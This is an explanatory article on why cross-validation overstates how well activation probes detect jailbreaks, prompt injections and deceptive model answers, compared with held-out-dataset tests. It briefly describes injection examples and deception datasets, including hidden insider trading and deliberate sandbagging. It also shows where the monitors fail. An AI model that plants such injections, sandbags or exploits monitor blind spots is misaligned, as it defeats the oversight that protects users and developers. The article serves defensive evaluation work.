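# Evaluating classifiers on held-out datasets alongside cross-validation

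## Classifiers, datasets and domains

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Developers train it on correctly labelled examples, then have to estimate how well it will do on unlabelled inputs. The usual method, random cross-validation, tests the classifier on examples from the same datasets as its training examples. A stricter method keeps whole datasets out of training and tests the classifier on those. The two scores can differ greatly, which is the reason for reporting both.

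Companies that run language models want filters that catch malicious prompts, including requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in an email, a web page or some other text the model will read). A single public dataset rarely covers all of these, so developers pool several. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. One of them, AdvBench, supplies 520 blunt requests, such as one for ways to get and use firearms illegally. Another, InjecAgent, supplies 1,054 conversations in which a software tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction, such as to email the user's search history to a stranger. The benign data include Dolly, a set of everyday questions (such as how hardwood differs from softwood), and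 10,000 messages from the email archive of the energy company Enron. For testing, Fomin merged one very small dataset into a very similar one, which left 17. Six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign ones and six contain both.

### Training, validation and test data

A developer would learn very little from scoring the filter on the same prompts used to build it. *Cross-validation*, a page in the user guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that a model that simply repeated the labels it had seen would get a perfect score but be useless on new data. This failure is called overfitting.

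Developers divide their data into three parts. They use the training data to set the classifier's internal numbers, and the validation data to choose between versions of the classifier, for example versions trained with twenty different settings. They leave the test data untouched until the choice is final, then report the classifier's score on them. The validation and test data have to be separate because the version that scores best on any given set of examples does so partly by luck, so its score on that set tends to be higher than it would be on new examples.

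A single split wastes data, since the test examples never contribute to training. K-fold cross-validation avoids this by using every example for both training and testing. With k = 5 and Fomin's pool, the developer shuffles the 105,000 prompts and divides them into five equal parts, or folds, of 21,000. The developer trains a classifier on four folds and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this with a new classifier until each fold has been the test set once. The average of the five scores is the cross-validation score. Every prompt is tested exactly once, by a classifier that did not train on it.

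In cross-validation, a random fifth of the data is a fair sample of future prompts if all the prompts, including the future ones, are independent and identically distributed (iid). "Identically distributed" means that every prompt is drawn from the same distribution, and "independent" means that one draw gives no information about the next. Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, point out that modern data are often not iid because they come from several sources, each with its own way of generating examples.

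Fomin's pool certainly fails it. The largest extraction dataset, Mosscap, consists of attempts to get a secret password out of a chatbot. All 10,114 prompts filed under it begin with the same instructions to the chatbot, including the same password. Someone who has read a hundred of them can roughly predict the next one but has learned almost nothing about what an injection hidden in a spreadsheet looks like.

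### Domains

A *domain* is a source of examples with its own distribution of inputs and labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes each domain d by a joint probability distribution P(Xᵈ, Yᵈ), where X is the input and Y is the label, and the dataset Dᵈ is an iid sample from that distribution. The iid assumption therefore holds within each domain but not when data from different domains are pooled.

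The distribution covers both inputs and labels, so domains can differ in several ways at once. The inputs may differ, as office emails differ from trivia questions. The proportion of positives may also differ. None of the Enron messages are malicious, while 95% of the examples are malicious in BIPIA, a dataset with attacks hidden in emails, tables and code. Finally, the labelling rule may differ, because two teams of labellers may disagree about when a rude or evasive request becomes an attack.

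Counting each dataset as one domain is a slightly rough convention. For example, Fomin merged Gandalf, a dataset of 114 prompts, into Mosscap. Both datasets had the same standing instructions and the same aim of extracting the password, so for practical purposes they were one domain.

### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers of this kind output a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold above which a prompt counts as malicious. Suppose a classifier scores ten prompts. The five malicious ones get 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five benign ones get 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

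| Threshold | Malicious prompts caught | False positive rate | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 80% | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 80% | 0.88 |

Accuracy is the share of all ten prompts that the filter classifies correctly. It is 80% in both rows, although the first filter flags a benign prompt and the second misses one more attack. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that the filter flags, so it differs between the two rows.

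AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a threshold. *ROC and AUC*, a page of Google's machine-learning course, describes it as the chance that a random malicious prompt scores above a random benign one. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The malicious prompt at 0.60 scores below the benign one at 0.70, and the malicious prompt at 0.30 scores below the benign ones at 0.70 and 0.40. The other 22 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A high AUC means that some threshold separates the classes fairly well, but it doesn't identify that threshold, and the right one for one dataset may be badly wrong for another.

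The false positive rate matters more than a balanced test set suggests, because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. If one prompt in a thousand is malicious, the filter in the first row would catch 80 attacks in 100,000 prompts and flag 19,980 harmless ones. False positives also add up within a task for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran published detectors over the harmless tool outputs of AgentDojo, a test suite for agents. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of them. It would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because a task usually involves several outputs and one flag is enough to halt it.

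### Probes

Fomin's classifier does not read the text of a prompt directly. It is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the activations. Fomin took the 4,096 numbers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, computes in its final layer at the end of the user's message. Call that list h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

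score = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b. The language model itself stays as it was.

Probes are attractive because they add little cost. A second language model could also judge every prompt, but that might double the cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the monitored model already produces the activations when it processes the prompt, so the only extra expense is the probe. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model, to catch misuse. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, so new domains are a practical concern for at least one large developer.

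Alain and Bengio introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to see how easily a simple classifier could tell categories apart at each layer of a network. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell applied the method to language models in 2023, training probes to predict whether a statement was true, and Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes could fail on sentences as simple as negations. Probes that filter prompts may be unreliable too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) warns that harmful and harmless requests use visibly different words in most datasets, so a probe that scores well may only be detecting keywords.

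### Two questions

Testing on random folds measures how well the filter does on more prompts from the datasets it trained on, while testing on held-out datasets measures how well it does on datasets it didn't train on.

Geras and Sutton make this precise for data from K sources. Random cross-validation estimates the error on a new example from one of those same K sources. If each source in turn is used as the test set and the others as the training data, cross-validation instead estimates the error on an unseen source after training on K − 1 sources.

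The choice between random folds and held-out datasets depends on how the classifier will be used. Random folds work well for a company that has labelled a random part of a huge archive from a few known sources. A filter meant to catch next year's attacks should be tested on held-out datasets. Fomin's probe had an AUC of 0.996 with random folds and 0.912 with held-out datasets. This means that, given one positive and one negative example, it ranked them in the wrong order about 4 times in 1,000 in the first test and about 88 times in 1,000 in the second. The most likely cause of the drop is *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training datasets but not in new ones, though it is harder to say how much of the drop they explain.

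The phrase "held-out test set" can be misleading here. Six of Fomin's datasets come with an official test portion. The probe never trained on those portions and still scored 0.997 on them, as high as in cross-validation, but it had trained on other examples from the same datasets. The stricter test requires a dataset that was left out of training entirely.

The held-out score indicates performance on future data only to the extent that the available datasets resemble that data. Fomin concedes that it may underestimate or overestimate performance if the datasets do not resemble real traffic.

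### Where the idea comes from

Geras and Sutton wrote in 2013 that researchers already commonly split cross-validation folds by source, such as the author of a text or the person in a brain recording. They knew of no theoretical analysis of the practice, so they provided one and tested it on Amazon reviews from ten product categories, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews in each. Random folds underestimated the error that a simple classifier made on a new category, while folds by category overestimated it. With more categories or more reviews, the estimate from folds by category approached the true error, but the estimate from random folds converged to a different value.

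Their analysis assumed sources of equal size. In *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, Afendras and Markatou (2016) criticised this assumption as too restrictive. Their criticism applies fairly strongly to prompt datasets, because Fomin's range from 400 to 15,000 examples.

Machine-learning researchers working on *domain generalization*, which aims to build classifiers that perform well in unseen domains, had meanwhile adopted the same design, mostly for images. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz listed leave-one-domain-out cross-validation as one of three ways to choose between models, and said all three were often used but rarely distinguished. They also noted that it assumes the training domains and future ones come from a common population of domains. Medical researchers use a version in which the sources are groups of patients. *Cross-cohort gut microbiome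 associations with immune checkpoint inhibitor response in advanced melanoma* (2022) called it "leave one dataset out". *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) still uses Geras and Sutton's term, multiple-source cross-validation.

Fomin applied leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO), without claiming it as a new protocol, to classifiers of prompt attacks, where it was not yet common, and measured the difference it made. Others have since used it. In *Gate AI*, for example, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) score a detector by five-fold cross-validation on 16 public benchmarks and run LODO as one of ten checks on the result.

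Evaluators can hold out data only if they control the training. Someone choosing among finished detectors can only try to find out what data they were trained on. Liu did this for PIGuard, one of fifteen released detectors in the comparison, and found 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA in its training data. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

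## Why random folds overstate performance on a new dataset

### What each procedure estimates

Suppose a developer has K labelled datasets. Dataset k holds nₖ examples from its own distribution Pₖ, and there are N examples in all. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is its correct label. Training on all K datasets produces a classifier f. The loss L(f(x), y) is 1 if f gives x the wrong label and 0 if it gives x the right one. Random cross-validation estimates

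R_pool = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Pₖ

E stands for an average over examples and Σₖ for a sum over the K datasets. R_pool is the error rate of a classifier trained on every dataset the developer already has, measured on the mixture of those datasets.

The error on the next dataset needs another ingredient. Geras and Sutton assume that the sources themselves come from a population, so that each Pₖ is an independent draw from a distribution over distributions. Call this the *meta-distribution*, Q. The error on a new dataset is

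R_new = E[L(f(x), y)], with P drawn from Q and then (x, y) drawn from P

The classifier f is trained without data from the new P. Leave-one-dataset-out testing estimates R_new for a classifier trained on K − 1 datasets. The two error rates would be equal if every draw from Q gave the same distribution, but otherwise R_new is usually larger.

Neither procedure strictly measures the error of the one classifier that the developer will deploy. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, proved for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population. R_pool and R_new are best read as the average errors of the classifiers that the same training method might have produced.

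R_new can exceed R_pool even when nothing in the data is misleading. In an example discussed by Afendras and Markatou, three sources each supply ten numbers, with variance 1 and means −μ, 0 and μ. The model is the average of the training numbers, and the loss is the squared distance between that average and a test number. If the middle source is left out, the training average is close to 0, and the expected loss is 1.05 however large μ is. (Afendras and Markatou see this as a flaw in Geras and Sutton's definition of the error.) If either outer source is left out, the training average is about μ/2 from 0, on the opposite side of 0 from the omitted source, and the expected loss is 1.05 + 2.25μ². For μ = 2, the three held-out losses average about 7. Random folds give about 4, because every training set then contains some numbers from all three sources. The difference is due entirely to the distance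 between the sources.

### A toy case with a shortcut

Classification adds a worse problem, because a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of what the label describes. Suppose there are ten datasets of 1,000 prompts each, five containing only malicious prompts and five containing only benign ones. Each dataset has its own formatting, such as emails with subject lines or numbered questions. One classifier uses only the formatting and has learned which formats went with which label. Another ignores the formatting and classifies 80% of prompts correctly from their content.

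| Classifier | Accuracy in random folds | Accuracy on a new dataset, half malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the formatting | 100% | 50% |
| Reads only the content | 80% | 80% |

With five random folds, every test prompt has about 800 prompts from its own dataset in the training data, all with the same formatting and the same label. The format reader therefore classifies every test prompt correctly. In the new dataset, all the prompts share one unfamiliar format, so it gives them all the same label, which is correct for half of them. A developer who relied on random folds would pick this classifier, which is useless on the new dataset, over one that works fairly well there.

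Leave-one-dataset-out testing would reverse the choice, but it might even understate the format reader's performance. When a malicious dataset is held out, the training data contain five benign datasets and four malicious ones, so a classifier that falls back on the more common label will call the whole held-out dataset benign. When a benign dataset is held out, the same classifier will call it all malicious, so the score is 0% rather than 50%. Developers can avoid this by giving the two classes equal total weight in training, as Fomin did.

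The toy case requires that the classifier can tell the datasets apart and that the dataset predicts the label. If all ten datasets were half malicious, the formatting would not predict the label, and the format reader would score 50% in random folds too. The second condition holds for most of Fomin's pool, since 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class.

### Datasets are easy to tell apart

Fomin checked the first condition by training a separate classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time when given the raw activations of Llama-3.1-8B's final layer.

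It did better still, at 96.6%, with features from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The SAE Fomin used turns 4,096 activations from layer 27 into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are non-zero for a typical token. Each raw activation tends to mix several concepts, while each SAE feature is meant to stand for just one, such as role-play or email headers. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would score 5.6%, and always guessing the largest dataset would score about 14%.

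Medical data give a similar result. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) pooled 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources. A neural network given the recording and the patient's age and sex identified the source correctly 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. Given only the diagnoses, it was correct 62.5% of the time, so the sources differed in their labels as well as their inputs.

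This kind of check takes little effort and is worth running on any pool of datasets. It can show that a classifier is able to identify which dataset an example came from, but not whether a classifier trained to detect attacks uses that information as a shortcut.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To see which features the attack classifier did rely on, Fomin trained it on SAE features and looked at its weights. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and let wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its weight when dataset i is left out. The *retention* of feature j is

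rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Retention is the share of a feature's weight that remains after removing the dataset whose removal reduces it most. Suppose a feature has weight 2.0 in the full classifier, between 1.7 and 2.1 in seventeen of the refitted classifiers, and 0.06 in the last one. Its retention is 0.03, because nearly all of its weight depended on a single dataset. If the weight changes sign in any refit, the ratio r is negative. Fomin limits r to the range from 0 to 2 and ignores features whose original weight is practically zero.

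Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google (44%). These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and a cut-off of 0.7 gives 56%. With the cut-off at 0.5, the share is 25% among the top 20 features and 43% among the top 200. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate, somewhere between a seventh and a half.

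Some of the shortcuts would be hard to spot without leaving out a whole dataset. Eight of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones, so a careful developer might have distrusted them anyway. The other six were active at least one and a half times as often on malicious prompts and looked like good attack detectors. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out jayavibhav, a dataset of jailbreaks and injections that is half benign. The split between eight and six depends heavily on the cutoff, since only one of the 14 was active at least twice as often on malicious prompts.

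Low retention shows that a feature depends on a particular dataset, which is a warning sign but not proof that the feature is spurious. Mosscap is the only large set of password-extraction attempts in the pool, so a feature that truly detected password extraction would get most of its weight from Mosscap and lose that weight when Mosscap was left out. The formula cannot distinguish that feature from one that recognises Mosscap's standing instructions. This ambiguity is serious because six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama trace back to Mosscap.

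### Do shortcuts cause the gap?

If these features caused the drop on new datasets, deleting them should raise the held-out score. Fomin deleted the 14 shortcuts on Llama, and the average held-out AUC over the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on deepset and fell by 2.4 on jayavibhav. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, while David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, interpret the result as a finding that shortcuts do not cause it.

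The weaker reading is better supported. Fourteen features out of 131,072 are very few, and others can carry the same information.

Fomin's other test removed directions instead of features. A direction is a weighted combination of the 4,096 raw activations. Fomin took the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets and subtracted them from every prompt's activations before training the attack classifier. Overall held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02 points on average over ten tries. Removing the dataset-distinguishing directions had much larger effects on some datasets, raising accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and lowering it by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

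The 16 directions must therefore have helped the classifier on some datasets it had never seen, which a pure shortcut would not do. Fomin concludes that information about the dataset and information about harm partly overlap. Some overlap is inevitable in this pool because AdvBench is all malicious and Dolly is all benign, so a direction that separates the two will also partly separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

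Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, and none came close to closing the gap, which was 8.4 points of AUC on Llama.

| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Training a representation that hides the dataset from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Weighting examples by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
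| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign examples | 0.0 |
| Deleting the 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

These failures are weak evidence against shortcuts, because most of the remedies would also fail in the toy case, where a shortcut causes the entire gap. Reweighting changes how much each dataset counts, but each format still occurs with only one label, so a classifier that uses only the format still scores 100% in training. Hiding the dataset also fails. The dataset determines the label, so removing all information about the dataset from a representation also removes all information about the label.

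A more convincing test keeps the classifier fixed and changes the data. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on one malicious and one benign dataset at a time, and the probes scored at least 98% on test prompts from the same two datasets. A language model then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts but kept their phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. When the same prompts were reworded, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% on the two datasets the paper reports, so phrasing was clearly driving the predictions. Simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases also scored between 84% and 100% on the original data, which suggests the probes had little need to learn anything deeper.

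Wang and colleagues' training sets were close to the toy case, with one dataset per class. Fomin's pool is far more varied, so its shortcuts may be weaker.

Better training data can also stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) studied probes meant to detect when a language model states a falsehood. They suspected that many of these probes really detected whether the model was following instructions, since in most training data the honest answer is also the one that follows instructions. To check, they asked the model to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. On tests of this kind, a probe trained on plain true and false statements had an AUC of 0.105, far worse than guessing.

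The researchers then trained a similar probe with one more topic and extra examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer. Its AUC on the same test was 1.000, which is unsurprising because they designed the extra examples for this purpose. A separate test provides better evidence. In that test, true and false answers both followed a prompt to play a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The new probe scored 0.976, against 0.885 for the similar older probe and between 0.325 and 0.901 for all the earlier ones. Breaking a misleading correlation in the training data improved performance on another kind of data, as we would expect if the correlation had been causing the failures. Other confounders probably remain, because an older probe on another model scored almost perfectly on all the tests for known confounders but only 0.171 on the role-play test.

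These experiments make it likely that shortcuts cause a good part of the gap for prompt classifiers, but they do not measure how much of the gap shortcuts cause in Fomin's pool. One way to measure this would be to add benign prompts in the same format to each all-malicious dataset, and malicious ones to each all-benign dataset, then retrain and see how much the held-out score improves.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. They also warned that a good score on external data does not rule out such shortcuts. A shortcut that also works in the held-out dataset will raise both the cross-validation score and the held-out score, so you can't detect it from the gap between them.

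### Causes other than shortcuts

Duplicate prompts inflate the random-fold score because the classifier is tested on prompts it may have memorized. If a prompt appears twice in the pool and one copy is in the test fold, five random folds put the other copy in the training data about 80% of the time. Holding out whole datasets prevents this for copies within one dataset, but copies shared between datasets can still inflate the held-out score.

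*Labelling rules* that differ between datasets lower the score of even a classifier that has learned its training labels perfectly. If the new dataset's labellers disagree with the old ones about 10% of prompts, its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. A better classifier would not fix these errors, although they look like failures to generalise. Leinonen and colleagues had this problem with heart recordings from five sources. Four sources used one coding standard and the fifth used another, which had no code for a normal rhythm in an otherwise abnormal recording, so the researchers had to predict that label from the other 16 diagnoses. Two cardiologists helped to match the codes, but the researchers still expected differences in practice to remain, partly because machines had produced some labels and doctors others.

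*Class balance* can lower accuracy without any change in how well the classifier handles either class. A filter that catches 60% of attacks and passes 98% of benign prompts has an accuracy of 79% on a balanced dataset. On one that is 95% malicious, like BIPIA, its accuracy is 62%. AUC within a single dataset does not depend on class balance.

A classifier can raise its AUC over several groups of examples by telling the groups apart, if they have different proportions of positives. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case in RAGTruth, a dataset for detecting hallucinations (claims that a language model makes up). For one model, 86% of the answers contained hallucinations when the task was to turn structured data into prose, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for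 summaries. A rule that flagged every answer to the first task and no others had an AUC of 0.71. The leading detector, ReDeEP, had 0.73 or 0.75 depending on the version. Within the three tasks, the 0.73 version scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58. Most of its apparent skill came from the difference in hallucination rates between tasks, and a new dataset need not have the same difference.

*Harder inputs* lower the held-out score whether or not the dataset is new to the classifier. Comparing that score with the score of a classifier trained on the same dataset shows how much of the loss comes from difficulty. Fomin's held-out accuracy on deepset was 77.7%, and a probe trained on other deepset prompts reached only 80.2% on the small official test set, so deepset is difficult even for a classifier that has trained on it. Held-out accuracy on jayavibhav was lower, at 69.1%, but a probe trained on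 that dataset reached 94.5%, so difficulty explains little of the loss.

Finally, harm itself may look different in different datasets. David and Fomin computed, for each source of attacks, the direction in a model's activations from benign prompts to malicious ones. On Gemma-4-12B, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.18, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A direction averaged over all sources but one separated the remaining source's attacks from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.74. Appending a short instruction to each prompt before reading the activations raised this to about 0.93, with no new training data. An instruction to classify the prompt also raised the probes' held-out AUC on Gemma by 3.2 points.

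Part of the loss on new datasets may thus come from where and how the probe reads the model, and developers can reduce it without identifying any shortcuts. But misaligned directions are not the full explanation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same transfer test gave 0.93 even without an added instruction, yet the instruction to classify still improved the held-out AUC by 3.8 points, slightly more than on Gemma.

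## How large the gap is in published tests

In published tests, the gap between cross-validation and held-out scores ranges from almost nothing to a drop from near-perfect to chance. Its size depends heavily on which datasets the researchers held out and how varied the training data were, so one study's gap is a poor guide to another's.

### Prompt attacks

Fomin tested linear probes on four language models, using both random cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing on the same 105,000 prompts. The number at the end of each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters. Qwen is a family of open models from Alibaba.

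| Language model | AUC, random folds | AUC, held-out datasets | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.9 |

The four probes differ by at most 0.003 with random folds and by as much as 0.091 on held-out datasets. A developer who ran only cross-validation would have had no reason to prefer Gemma to the smallest Qwen model, although the Qwen probe puts more than twice as many pairs in the wrong order on new datasets. (Fomin gives the last gap as 16.5 points, slightly less than the difference between the two scores.)

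The two smallest models have the largest gaps, but a larger model does not always do better. Fomin also held out datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and the AUC was 0.910, practically the same as for Llama-3.1-8B, a model almost nine times smaller. The gap for Llama-3.3-70B is unknown because cross-validation at that size would have taken too much compute. Replacing the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B with a small neural network, which is more flexible, didn't help either, as the held-out AUC was only 0.841.

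The held-out scores for Gemma and Qwen are probably a little too high, because Fomin chose the layer and token position that gave the best held-out accuracy for those models.

For each of the six datasets with official test portions, we can compare two Llama-3.1-8B probes, one trained on the rest of that dataset and one not trained on it.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, official test portion | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap (points) |
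|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The change looks larger when expressed as error rates. Enron contains only benign emails, so every error is a false positive, and the share of emails the probe flagged rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Mosscap contains only attacks, and the share the probe missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. The probe lost almost no accuracy on SafeGuard. The small gap on deepset may not be real, since its official test set has only 116 prompts, which gives that score a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The two accuracy columns also use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

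Most of the datasets in the pool contain only one class. To check whether scoring a probe on such datasets creates the gap, Fomin recalculated it on the mixed datasets alone. Across the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, the gap averaged 12.5 points and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2, so single-class test sets are unlikely to be responsible. These appear to be points of accuracy, like the other weighted averages in the paper, so they are not comparable with the 8.4 points of AUC.

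With BIPIA included, the average rises to 41.1 points, but this number is hard to interpret. If the average is weighted by dataset size, the probe must have classified only about 9% of BIPIA correctly. In the main results it classified 63.1% correctly, which would put the average near 21 points. Fomin may have retrained the probes on the mixed datasets alone for this check, but does not say so. The 12.5-point figure is safer to quote.

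The probe's accuracy also varies widely between datasets, which an average doesn't show. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but when each was held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It let through 99.6% of the everyday questions in Dolly. On BIPIA its accuracy was 63.1%, far below the 95% that a filter would get by flagging everything.

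How hard a held-out dataset is also depends on the language model, so a good result on one model is weak evidence of a good result on another. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on the layer.

A probe with a large gap can still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the probe's held-out results with those of LlamaGuard, a filter released by Meta. At the thresholds used, the probe flagged 3.7% of benign prompts and LlamaGuard flagged 3.0%. The probe caught 53.1% of the injections hidden in emails, tables and code, compared with 27.4% for LlamaGuard. On plain harmful requests, LlamaGuard caught 97.4% and the probe 64.7%. Developers should judge a detector by its held-out score, since the gap mainly measures how much cross-validation would have overstated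 its performance.

### A larger pool of prompts

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test on 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts, about a third of them malicious. It shares an author, a company and 18 datasets with the first study, so it extends that study but does not independently confirm it.

David and colleagues used only Llama-3.1-8B but compared five probe designs. Two are linear. One reads the last token of the user's message, and the other reads the average of the last 16 tokens. The other three designs pass every token of the message through a small neural network, then combine the results by taking a plain average, a weighted average with learned weights (attention), or the highest values.

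| Probe design | Mean AUC, 7 mixed datasets | Accuracy, all 29 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 80.0% |
| Network, plain average | 0.844 | 79.8% |
| Network, attention | 0.918 | 81.0% |
| Network, highest values | 0.879 | 82.1% |

With random folds, the last-token probe had an AUC of 0.998, which varied by about 0.0001 from fold to fold. On held-out datasets, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.164 from dataset to dataset. A developer who ran only cross-validation would see a very high and very stable score, but on new data it would be lower and much less stable.

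The mean AUCs cover only seven datasets, because each of the other 22 contains a single class and has no AUC of its own. These means average the AUCs computed within each dataset, whereas Fomin computes AUC by ranking the prompts of all datasets together, so the mean of 0.814 and Fomin's 0.912 do not measure the same thing.

The loss is greater at the low false positive rates that a working filter needs. David and colleagues set the threshold separately for each mixed dataset so that the last-token probe flagged 1% of its benign prompts. The probe then caught 38.9% of attacks on average, compared with 97.4% in cross-validation. It caught 93.5% on SafeGuard, 14.4% on Qualifire and 0.5% on AgentDojo, though the AgentDojo figure is uncertain because that dataset has only about 50 benign prompts. If anything, these results overstate how well the probe would work in practice, because setting a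 threshold this way requires labelled examples from the new dataset, which a developer would not normally have.

The worst failure was on APIGen-MT, a set of 2,500 harmless conversations in which a language model uses software tools. All five probe designs flagged at least 97% of them as attacks. This is probably partly because the other agent datasets, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, are almost entirely malicious, so conversations of this kind are associated with attacks in the training data. A company using any of these probes to monitor such an agent would have blocked nearly all of its legitimate work, despite a cross-validation score of 0.998.

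No probe design was reliably best on unseen data. On xLAM, another harmless tool-use dataset, the attention and highest-value probes classified more than 99% of examples correctly, while the other three classified at most 22.2% correctly. The order reversed on InjecAgent, where the last-token probe detected every attack and the highest-value probe, the most accurate design overall, detected 6.6%.

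The two studies share a language model, a layer and 17 of the held-out datasets (counting Gandalf as part of Mosscap), so comparing them gives a rough idea of how more training data affects held-out accuracy. The pool in *Latent Undertow* has eleven extra datasets. On 15 of the 17 shared datasets, its linear probe's held-out accuracy was within about 8 points of Fomin's result, sometimes above and sometimes below. Accuracy on HarmBench stayed at 43%. Accuracy fell by 23 points on BIPIA, and from 98.0% to 60.9% on OpenOrca, a set of ordinary instructions. The training procedures differed slightly, so the extra data may not have caused these drops, but it clearly did not close the gap.

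### Deception and falsehood

Researchers who study deception have fewer datasets, and they often train a probe on one and test it on another. This is a harder test than holding out one of 17 datasets, because the probe was trained on only one kind of lie.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has released three datasets of honest and deceptive answers by Llama-3.3-70B. The model plays a role in one, hides insider trading in another, and deliberately answers test questions wrongly (sandbagging) in the third. An independent researcher trained probes on each dataset, using the activations of five smaller open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The average AUC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91 on other examples from the same dataset. The average over the 30 tests on a different dataset was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

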